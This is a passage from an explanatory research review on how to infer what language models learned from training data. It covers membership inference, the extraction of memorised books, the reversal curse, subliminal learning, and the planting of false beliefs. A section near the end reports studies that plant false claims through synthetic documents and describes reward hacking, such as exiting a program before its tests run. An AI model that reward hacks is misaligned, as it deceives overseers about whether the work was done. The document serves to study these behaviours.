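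Detection depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the model. On XSum, the detection rate for GPT-2 fell from 82.6% with full fine-tuning to 1.5% with LoRA, and for Llama 2 it fell from 99.0% to 17.6%. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, and for the larger models they used the same learning rate as for full fine-tuning, so some of the gap may arise because the LoRA models learned less overall. More training data also makes detection harder. As the training set for one LoRA model grew from 10,000 to 250,000 texts, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724.

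Emails from the energy company Enron were the hardest material. Across four models, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.89, but at a 1% false-positive rate the test detected only 1.7% to 3.4% of members, compared with the 1% that flagging texts at random would detect.

Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, propose another test that doesn't need the base model. It puts similar text into the prompt and measures how much this raises the log-probability of the text under test. Text the model was trained on should gain little, because training has already made most of the possible improvement. On medical conversations, the method had an AUC of 0.942, while two earlier tests reached 0.847 and 0.837. On news summaries, it detected 51.8% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The Error Zone score was tested on different models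 and datasets, so these figures don't show which method is better.

In *Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026), Yin, Li and colleagues assume that an example was used in training and try to tell whether the model saw the original prompt or a version that another language model had rewritten. Their classifier uses log-probabilities, the ranks of the correct tokens, and how both changed from the base model.

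### Why pretraining is harder

Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no useful "before" model. When Ilić and colleagues used a randomly initialized model as the reference, the AUC fell from 0.895 to 0.591. An outsider therefore has to use another pretrained model, ideally one trained on the same kind of text but none of the same documents. Duan and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to find because developers all collect their text from the same web.

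"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" reports five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the training and test portions of the Pile, the models' training dataset. The AUC stayed below 0.6 in every domain except computer code. Over the whole Pile, the largest model's log-probability alone gave an AUC of 0.513, and subtracting the log-probability of the best reference model found raised it to 0.558.

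Duan and colleagues attribute poor detection partly to the size of the corpus and the fact that models usually train on it only about once. This agrees with the scaling law of Morris and colleagues, which predicts near-chance detection for such models. Duan and colleagues also found that non-members share many word sequences with the training data, which makes them less distinct from members. In the average unseen Wikipedia text, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data, compared with 76.9% for code.

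The tests are also sensitive to exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with others of similar meaning. A log-probability threshold flagged 10% of ordinary texts from outside the training data, but fewer than 3% of the altered training texts. The altered texts kept most of their information, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the model didn't learn a text's content.

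### Benchmarks that measure date or style

Several earlier studies had reported much better results on pretrained models. Many of them had no random split between training and held-out text, so they took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark of this kind, the members are Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards.

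Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that "blind" methods, which don't use the model, can tell members from non-members. On WikiMIA, the best published test detected 43.2% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while looking for dates detected 52.3% and a classifier based on word counts detected 94.7%. Blind methods beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks they tested, though by less than one percentage point on three of them.

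This means the published tests' scores on these benchmarks aren't evidence that the tests detect membership, though it doesn't prove that the model had no effect on those scores. Duan and colleagues measured the effect of dates directly by replacing the non-members from Wikipedia with articles written after August 2023. The AUC of the reference-model test on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

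Choosing texts from nearly the same date doesn't fully solve the problem. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a particular conference, because OpenAI released GPT-4 and the conference had its deadline that month.

Removing duplicates can cause a subtler bias. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two near-identical rare documents. Deduplication deletes one of them if both land in the training set, but keeps both if they land in the test set and the developer checks test documents only against training documents. The two sets then differ even though the original split was random.

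Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by using the order in which Pythia was trained on its texts. That order was random, so at step 97,000 the texts already used were members, and those still to come were non-members from the same distribution. On this split, blind classifiers and all six published tests did no better than guessing. The published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The margin of error was about 0.025 either way, so a very small effect could have gone unnoticed.

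Forgetting probably contributed to this result. Lesci and colleagues had found that much of Pythia's memorisation fades within about 25,000 steps. Wang and colleagues drew members evenly from everything the model had read so far, so it had read roughly three quarters of them more than 25,000 steps earlier. A test restricted to recently read texts might have done somewhat better.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts that were in the training data with texts that weren't, by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. It tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose training data is public. Among the methods that need no labelled examples, the old zlib test had the highest average AUC, at 0.68. The best method trained on labelled examples had the same AUC but did worse on kinds of text it hadn't trained on.

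The results behind this average vary widely by kind of text. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.88 on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, but only 0.57 on mathematical web pages. The number of copies in the training data doesn't explain the difference, because the ordinary web pages in the comparison had more copies than the mathematics problems and were still harder to detect. So membership tests may work for checking whether a model trained on a popular benchmark, even if they are nearly useless for an average web page.

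Shi and colleagues also repeated their tests with randomly chosen members instead of matched ones, which changed one method's AUC by 0.42. On mathematical web pages, AUC rose by 0.29 for plain log-probability and fell by 0.31 for the zlib test. A badly matched benchmark can therefore make a test look better or worse.

### Stronger attacks and larger samples

The weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that pretraining leaves little for them to detect. Hayes and colleagues investigated this with the kind of test that takes the most compute, training more than 4,000 reference models in all. Each model trained on a random half of the data, so about half of the models had trained on any given text. The test compares the target model's loss on the text with the losses of the reference models that had trained on it and of those that hadn't.

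The AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Adding reference models helped less and less, and going from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. Repeating the training data mattered more, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. This helps explain why fine-tuned models are easier targets, since developers often train them for several epochs on a small dataset.

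Weak evidence from single texts can add up. Suppose members score higher than non-members by only a tenth of a standard deviation, an AUC of about 0.53. With 1,000 texts in each group, the difference between the averages is about 2.2 times its standard error. With 10,000, it is about 7 times, which is very unlikely to be chance. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models, but only with many documents at once. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise describes testing a whole dataset as statistically much easier than testing one text.

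Pooling makes the choice of control even more important, because it also makes small biases statistically significant. If an author's published essays and unpublished drafts differ slightly in style, a comparison of 10,000 passages from each will detect that difference whether or not the model trained on the essays.

### The chance of reproducing a passage

Another approach is to test whether the model would write the text itself. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage and calculates the probability that it continues with the exact next 50 tokens. This is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to generate thousands of samples to look for a match. If every token has the same probability, the probabilities of the full continuation are as follows.

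| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 |
|---|---|
| 5% (bakery page before fine-tuning, −3.0 per token) | 1 in 10⁶⁵ |
| 11% (the same page after fine-tuning, −2.2 per token) | 1 in 10⁴⁸ |
| 87% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |

Fine-tuning made the bakery passage much more likely, but the model is still extremely unlikely to generate it. A model has a realistic chance of reproducing a 50-token passage only if it assigns a probability close to 1 to almost every token.

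*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used. Every ten characters in each book, the researchers took 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. *The Great Gatsby* alone yielded about 27,000 passages. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating the target from the prompt.

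Most of the models had not memorised most of the books by this measure, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. (This model is much larger and newer than the Llama 2 model from which Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the series.) The researchers got it to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only the first few words of the first chapter.

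### How long a passage has to be

Tests of exact reproduction also need a control, since a model can guess short or formulaic passages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles it had trained on and 5,000 from articles written after its training. When the model always picked the most likely token, it got the next ten tokens right for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

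The unseen articles were newer than the training articles, so this comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA. Newer articles may be harder to predict, in which case more than a quarter of the ten-token matches would be guesses. The date difference matters much less for 50-token matches. A difference in date or style could easily shift the average log-probability by 0.1 or 0.2 per token, which is enough to cause errors in a test that looks for small gains. But to reach the 0.1% threshold, the average for an unseen bakery page would have to rise from −2.7 to −0.14. A long exact passage is therefore much stronger evidence than a slightly higher likelihood.

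The prompt matters too. An earlier method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It found prompts that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a basketball player's remark from 2026, years after the model was trained. Success with this method therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised either one.

For books, they compared each training book with a newer one by the same author. They first removed quotations of older text from the newer book. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, an average of roughly 29% to 38% per token. The earlier study's threshold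 of 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token, was therefore very cautious.

By the new standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*, by a fourth author. A threshold based on one control book has no known false-positive rate, and another book might have contained a more predictable passage. But raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 only reduced the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* to 55.6%, so the finding doesn't depend on the threshold's exact value.

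Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. Within 100,000 attempts, one could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractable" only if it is above the threshold and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts.

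Someone without access to the probabilities has to rely on what the model writes. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts only long, nearly exact stretches of a book as evidence. This may miss some memorised text, but it avoids counting coincidental matches.

Even a long match doesn't show which file the model learned the text from. A famous paragraph may have entered the training data through reviews and quotation websites, though this is unlikely for an entire novel. Near-copies may also explain some cases in which a model completes text that researchers had removed from its training data, as Bordt and Pawelczyk's model did.

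Failure to extract a text is not evidence that the model never trained on it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, of which 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

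## Checks against other measures of what a model knows

The methods described so far use a model's token probabilities to infer what it learned. Researchers can check these inferences against other evidence, such as the model's internal activations, its written answers, its reasoning about related questions, and opinion surveys of people who follow the same news the model trained on. Some checks reveal knowledge that the probabilities did not reflect, while others show that probabilities can change for reasons unrelated to what the corpus says.

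### Ranking an answer without writing it

A model can give the right answer a tiny probability and still contain information that picks it out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks right answers above wrong ones:

knowledge score = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

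The score for a candidate answer can come from the model's token probabilities or from a classifier applied to the model's activations after it has processed the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two methods on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, used a language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them.

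One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, which seems to have misled Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
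| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the knowledge score is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but it isn't more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so the score based on these probabilities is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives 5/8, since a tie doesn't count as correct. The classifier ranks all eight pairs correctly.

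On average, the classifier's knowledge score was 40% higher than that of the best measure based on probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best probability measure was always the probability the model gives to an answer being true when asked to judge it, so a researcher who looks only at the probability of the model writing the answer would miss even more of what it knows. In 7.2% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong and the right answer had a probability below 1%, yet the classifier scored it above every wrong answer.

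Like the probes that Lynch and colleagues trained, the classifier may get part of its lead from recognising wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by testing it on different facts and making it rank answers to the same question, many of them the model's own plausible mistakes. With planted facts, a stricter control would be to train the same kind of classifier on the base model. If it also ranked the planted answers well there, it would be using something other than knowledge from the corpus.

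Relearning tests point to a similar gap in models after attempts to remove knowledge from them, so the claim that models have hidden knowledge seems well supported. How much of it larger models have is an open question, because Gekhman and colleagues' method takes so much compute that they tested only small ones.

Hidden knowledge also makes a rise in log-probability harder to interpret. If fine-tuning on bus magazines makes Gemma answer "Volvo Buses", the magazines may have added the fact to the model or only made it output a fact it already contained. A classifier ranking that answer first in the base model would be evidence for the second explanation.

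### One answer, several wordings

A model can also divide its probability among several ways of saying the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC" (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021, *Surface Form Competition*). A test that accepts only one of these words underestimates what the model knows.

Suppose the question is where to soak after a long day, and the test offers "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" as answers.

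| Wording | Probability after the question | Probability after a general opening |
|---|---|---|
| hot tub | 14% | not needed |
| jacuzzi | 10% | not needed |
| whirlpool bath | 4% | 0.1% |
| puddle | 6% | 1% |

The three names for a heated bath have a combined probability of 28%, but the test picks "puddle" because it has a probability of 6% and "whirlpool bath" has only 4%. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a general opening for the task. "Whirlpool bath" is 40 times as likely after the question as after the opening, while "puddle" is only 6 times as likely, so the corrected test picks "whirlpool bath".

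*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change the result if the total probability outside the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. In the example, 90% of the probability lies outside the choices and the gap is 2 percentage points, so competition could matter a great deal. If a better prompt gave "whirlpool bath" 60% and "puddle" 35%, only 5% would remain outside, which is less than the 25-point gap, so competition couldn't change the answer. Competing wordings do cause errors, but as the title states, moving probability onto the answer choices doesn't always make a model more accurate.

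The same problem can make a model seem to have lost knowledge in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a corpus always writes "patisserie" where other texts write "bakery", and in a given context fine-tuning lowers "bakery" from 20% to 8% and raises "patisserie" from 5% to 17%. The log-probability of "bakery" falls by 0.92, although the two words together have 25% both times. When the probability of one wording changes but the total for all wordings does not, fine-tuning has probably changed the model's vocabulary rather than its knowledge.

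### The first token and the written answer

Many multiple-choice tests compare the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the position where the answer would begin, without having the model write an answer. This takes little compute, but a model trained to chat may not begin its answer with a letter. For example, if the model gives "I" a probability of 90%, "B" 4% and "C" 2%, the test records B, even if the model would go on to write "I think the answer is C".

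*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers and concluded that the scores heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, especially on sensitive topics where a model may refuse to answer. The scores also depended more on the prompt's format and were more biased toward particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) then varied the questions in many ways and found written answers more robust than first-token scores in every tested model except Mistral, where the two were about equally robust and usually agreed. Both studies recommend examining the written answer directly.

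That advice is harder to follow when the aim is to measure a small change. A token can become much more likely without changing the written answer, as "cake" did in the three-token example. Fine-tuning may also change how a model begins its answers. A model fine-tuned on bakery articles might start with a full sentence where the base model wrote a letter, and this change in format would shift the logits of all four letters.

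One compromise is to supply an opening such as "My answer is" and score the complete answers that could follow it. *My Answer is C* tested only the first token, and it calls for checking whole-answer probabilities against the model's written text too. If the logits favour B but the model writes C, the researcher has probably measured the logits at the wrong position. The logits are a reasonable substitute for the written answer if the two agree across several prompt formats.

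### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, including one that names Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so the models couldn't have known the facts already. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first and others only with the description first.

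*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarises the finding that a model trained on "A is B", when prompted with "B is", gives A no higher a probability than random words. The low log-probability correctly reflects that the model can't produce the name (A) from the description (B), but it doesn't show that the sentence was absent from the corpus.

The likely reason is that models learn to predict text only from left to right. If the director's name always comes before the film, the model is trained to predict the film from the director but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method improved Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

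Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found another remedy, which is to train models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of compute, these models did far better on reversal tasks than conventionally trained models. They note that with conventional training the problem persists even after trillions of tokens, which they attribute to the large number of rare facts.

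The reversal curse results from how developers train models, and they can reduce it. But a researcher studying a finished model can't change its training, so they should write prompts in the order the corpus uses. If the bakery corpus says only that "the Lindqvist bakery opened in 1911", the researcher should compare years after "The Lindqvist bakery opened in". Comparing names after "The bakery that opened in 1911 was" might show no gain. A gain in both directions suggests either that the corpus stated the fact both ways or that the training method made up for the missing order.

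### When filler words lose probability

Next-token logits can also change a lot for reasons that have little to do with new knowledge. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions and compared their predictions for the first token of an answer with those of the original models. The original models often gave a high probability to filler words such as "the" and "a". Fine-tuning on short answers made these words less likely, and this alone could account for most of the measured difference.

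Suppose the context is "The Louvre is located in".

| Token | Before | After | Before, top two only | After, top two only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60% | 0.5% | – | – |
| Paris | 30% | 90% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Lyon | 3% | 9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| all others | 7% | 0.5% | – | – |

After training, the correct answer, "Paris", is three times as likely as before, but so is "Lyon", which is wrong. The model's preference for the right city over the wrong one is unchanged, so it has only learned to begin with the name of a city, not which city is right.

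Ye and colleagues remove the filler words by renormalising. They take the ten tokens with the highest logits in the fine-tuned model, look up the same ten in the original model, and apply the softmax formula to each set of ten separately. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

divergence = sum of p(v) × log(p(v) / p′(v)) over the ten tokens

Here p is the renormalised probability after fine-tuning and p′ is the renormalised probability before it. Using the top two tokens instead of the top ten gives a divergence of zero in the example. Using the full table, with "all others" counted as one token, gives about 1.05.

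The correction works only if the filler word drops out of the fine-tuned model's top ten. In the example, "the" is still in the top three, so a list of three would have included it and brought back most of the distortion. The list also omits any token that was likely before fine-tuning but ranked far lower afterwards. If the model had forgotten "Paris" completely, the measure would not count that loss directly, but the logit gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" would show it.

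Even after the correction, a bigger change didn't mean a model had learned more. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B whose predictions had changed more were less accurate on questions the original model had answered reliably. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240.

Ye and colleagues then took the parameters that training had changed most and reset them to their original values. For a model trained on 1,920 facts it hadn't known, resetting 20% of the parameters undid over 90% of the total change and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. Much of the change had made the model less accurate. The size of a logit difference measures how much training changed the model, but a separate test is needed to tell whether the model improved.

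### Owls in lists of numbers

Kocher and colleagues found words for cats near the top of their list for a model trained only on numbers. This is an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Velmurugan's *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) recounts their best-known experiment, in which they told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists, and it came to favour owls too.

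Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal and ask it to continue a sequence such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction, and the researchers then ask it for its favourite animal.

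Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the other. A model computes each token's logit by comparing its internal state with a vector that represents the token. These vectors have only thousands of entries, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so they can't all be independent. In their account, telling the teacher model to love owls raises the probability of "owl", and that of "087" rises slightly with it. Over thousands of number lists, the teacher therefore writes "087" a little too often, and training the student model to expect "087" also raises its probability of "owl".

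Zur and colleagues tested this with prompts instead of training. When they told Qwen 2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal went from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompt worked for 12 of 18 animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in the matching teacher's lists than in other teachers' lists. When Zur and colleagues stopped a teacher from writing tokens with a probability below 5%, the student's success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens carry only part of the preference.

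Later results suggest that entanglement is one cause among several. Velmurugan measured how well the similarity between an animal's and a number's output vectors predicts the effect of a prompt. The correlation was weak in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.188) and weaker in a 70-billion-parameter one (0.108). In two Qwen models that split numbers into several tokens, scoring the complete number showed no positive link between animals and numbers. These tests concern prompts, so they don't establish what happens during training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested training on number sequences and found that entanglement contributed to the transfer but wasn't its main cause.

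Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually faded when the system prompt changed. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced the effect in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was much less reliable. They compared the students with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the Pythia students gave the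 animal a higher probability than any control did. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% did.

Tang and colleagues also generated new lists that matched the originals only in how often each number occurred. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Number frequencies therefore account for much of the preference in Pythia, but the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more in OLMo.

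Subliminal learning is an awkward case because the usual check doesn't help. The logit of "owl" rises, and the model says that it likes owls. The two measures agree about the model, but both would mislead a researcher about the subject of the corpus. A control like that of Tang and colleagues can separate the model's preference from the corpus's subject. If the logit of "owl" rises after training on one teacher's numbers but not on another's, the rise depends on which teacher wrote the numbers.

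### Planted facts under questioning

A stronger test of whether a model has absorbed a claim is whether it uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 web texts. The claims ranged from plausible news to an obviously false law of gravity.

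Researchers taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A higher baking temperature should affect all three answers. The researchers also told models that their latest training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, and had another language model argue against the false claims over four turns.

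The fine-tuned models applied most of the claims in these tasks and usually kept to them when challenged. Asking one reasoning model to think for longer made little difference. When the researchers put the claims in the prompt instead, the models also used them, but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training models on documents with the relevant facts listed in the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting models still abandoned the facts more readily when challenged than models given ordinary fine-tuning.

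Belief in the most implausible claims was fragile. A model that had learned a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Measuring only the law's probability in physics problems would not have revealed this. The "before" score, which is the log-probability that the base model gave to the false option, is also useful in itself because it predicted much of the difference in how firmly claims took hold, with r² values near 0.6 on most tests.

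Slocum and colleagues also changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on a varied collection, but much worse when they had to reason from the claim. Two corpora could therefore produce similar gains on a direct question and very different effects on other questions.

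Their models also brought up the planted subjects in unrelated conversations, much as priming makes a model use a surprising word in unrelated contexts. The models sometimes named the planted subject when asked what false information they had recently trained on, and did so about equally often when asked about true information. The subject had become prominent whether or not the model treated the claim as true. Adding web text to the training data and starting each document with a special tag, which the model didn't have to predict, made the subject much less prominent without greatly weakening the model's belief in the claim.

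Classifiers trained on the models' activations for ordinary true and false statements classed most of the planted claims as true. But when Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers specifically to tell planted falsehoods from truths, the classifiers detected all but the most plausible claims. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims they detected, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the classifiers may have picked up on that.

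Even a claim that passes all the behavioural tests may not work like other beliefs in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) taught Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by exiting a program before its tests run. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, as bad medical advice did in Goodfire's experiment, but an instruction that calls the hacking acceptable prevents the misalignment.

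After training on about 56,000 documents, the model expressed the planted view and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny then trained it on coding problems that rewarded hacking. It became more misaligned than models without the planted view, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Part of this difference existed before the coding training, since the documents alone had worsened the model's behaviour on one test. In another experiment, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did steer later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that planting a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

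If a claim becomes more probable and the model also uses it in reasoning, that is good evidence that the model has learned more than the wording. If the model repeats the claim but rejects it after reasoning about it, the higher probability still shows what was in the documents, but it poorly predicts how the model will use the claim.

### News models and opinion surveys

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu and colleagues tested whether word probabilities reflect the attitudes in a corpus by comparing them with the audience's opinions. They fine-tuned BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, on coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or NPR. They trained each model on one outlet's coverage from the week before a survey, an average of 384 articles.

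They turned the survey questions into sentences with a blank. One says that closing most businesses "is ___" to address the outbreak, with "necessary" and "unnecessary" as the possible answers. The basic score is

score = P(word) in the fine-tuned model / P(word) in the base model

To deal with competing wordings, Chu and colleagues also added up the probabilities of synonyms, such as "required" for "necessary". They then compared the scores with the share of each outlet's audience that chose each answer.

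Over 32 questions, the correlation was 0.458. It was 0.274 for BERT without any news and 0.190 for the news models without synonyms. The result held for television and radio transcripts and for reworded questions. Grouping synonyms clearly mattered, but it may have had an unintended effect. The published formula counts synonyms in the numerator but not in the denominator, so a word with common synonyms can score well above 1 even if training changed nothing.

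On consumer confidence, the overall correlation was only 0.104. It was 0.376 for questions about how the country's economy had been doing, and negative for questions about the respondents' own past finances. The difference makes sense, because people know their own finances without reading the news.

The agreement suggests that changes in probability can reflect some of a corpus's attitudes as well as its vocabulary. But Chu and colleagues stress that they didn't measure causes. People often choose news that already fits their opinions, so a model can match an audience even if the news persuaded no one. A poor match doesn't show that the model learned the news incorrectly either, because the audience may disagree with its views.

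The correlation also combines differences between outlets with differences between questions. Some answers are popular with every audience, and a model can predict those without learning anything specific to one outlet. BERT without any news must have done this, since it gives the same scores for all four outlets. A stricter test would compare the Fox model with CNN's audience and the CNN model with Fox's. If the swapped models predicted the answers just as well, the scores would reflect that week's news rather than any one outlet's outlook.
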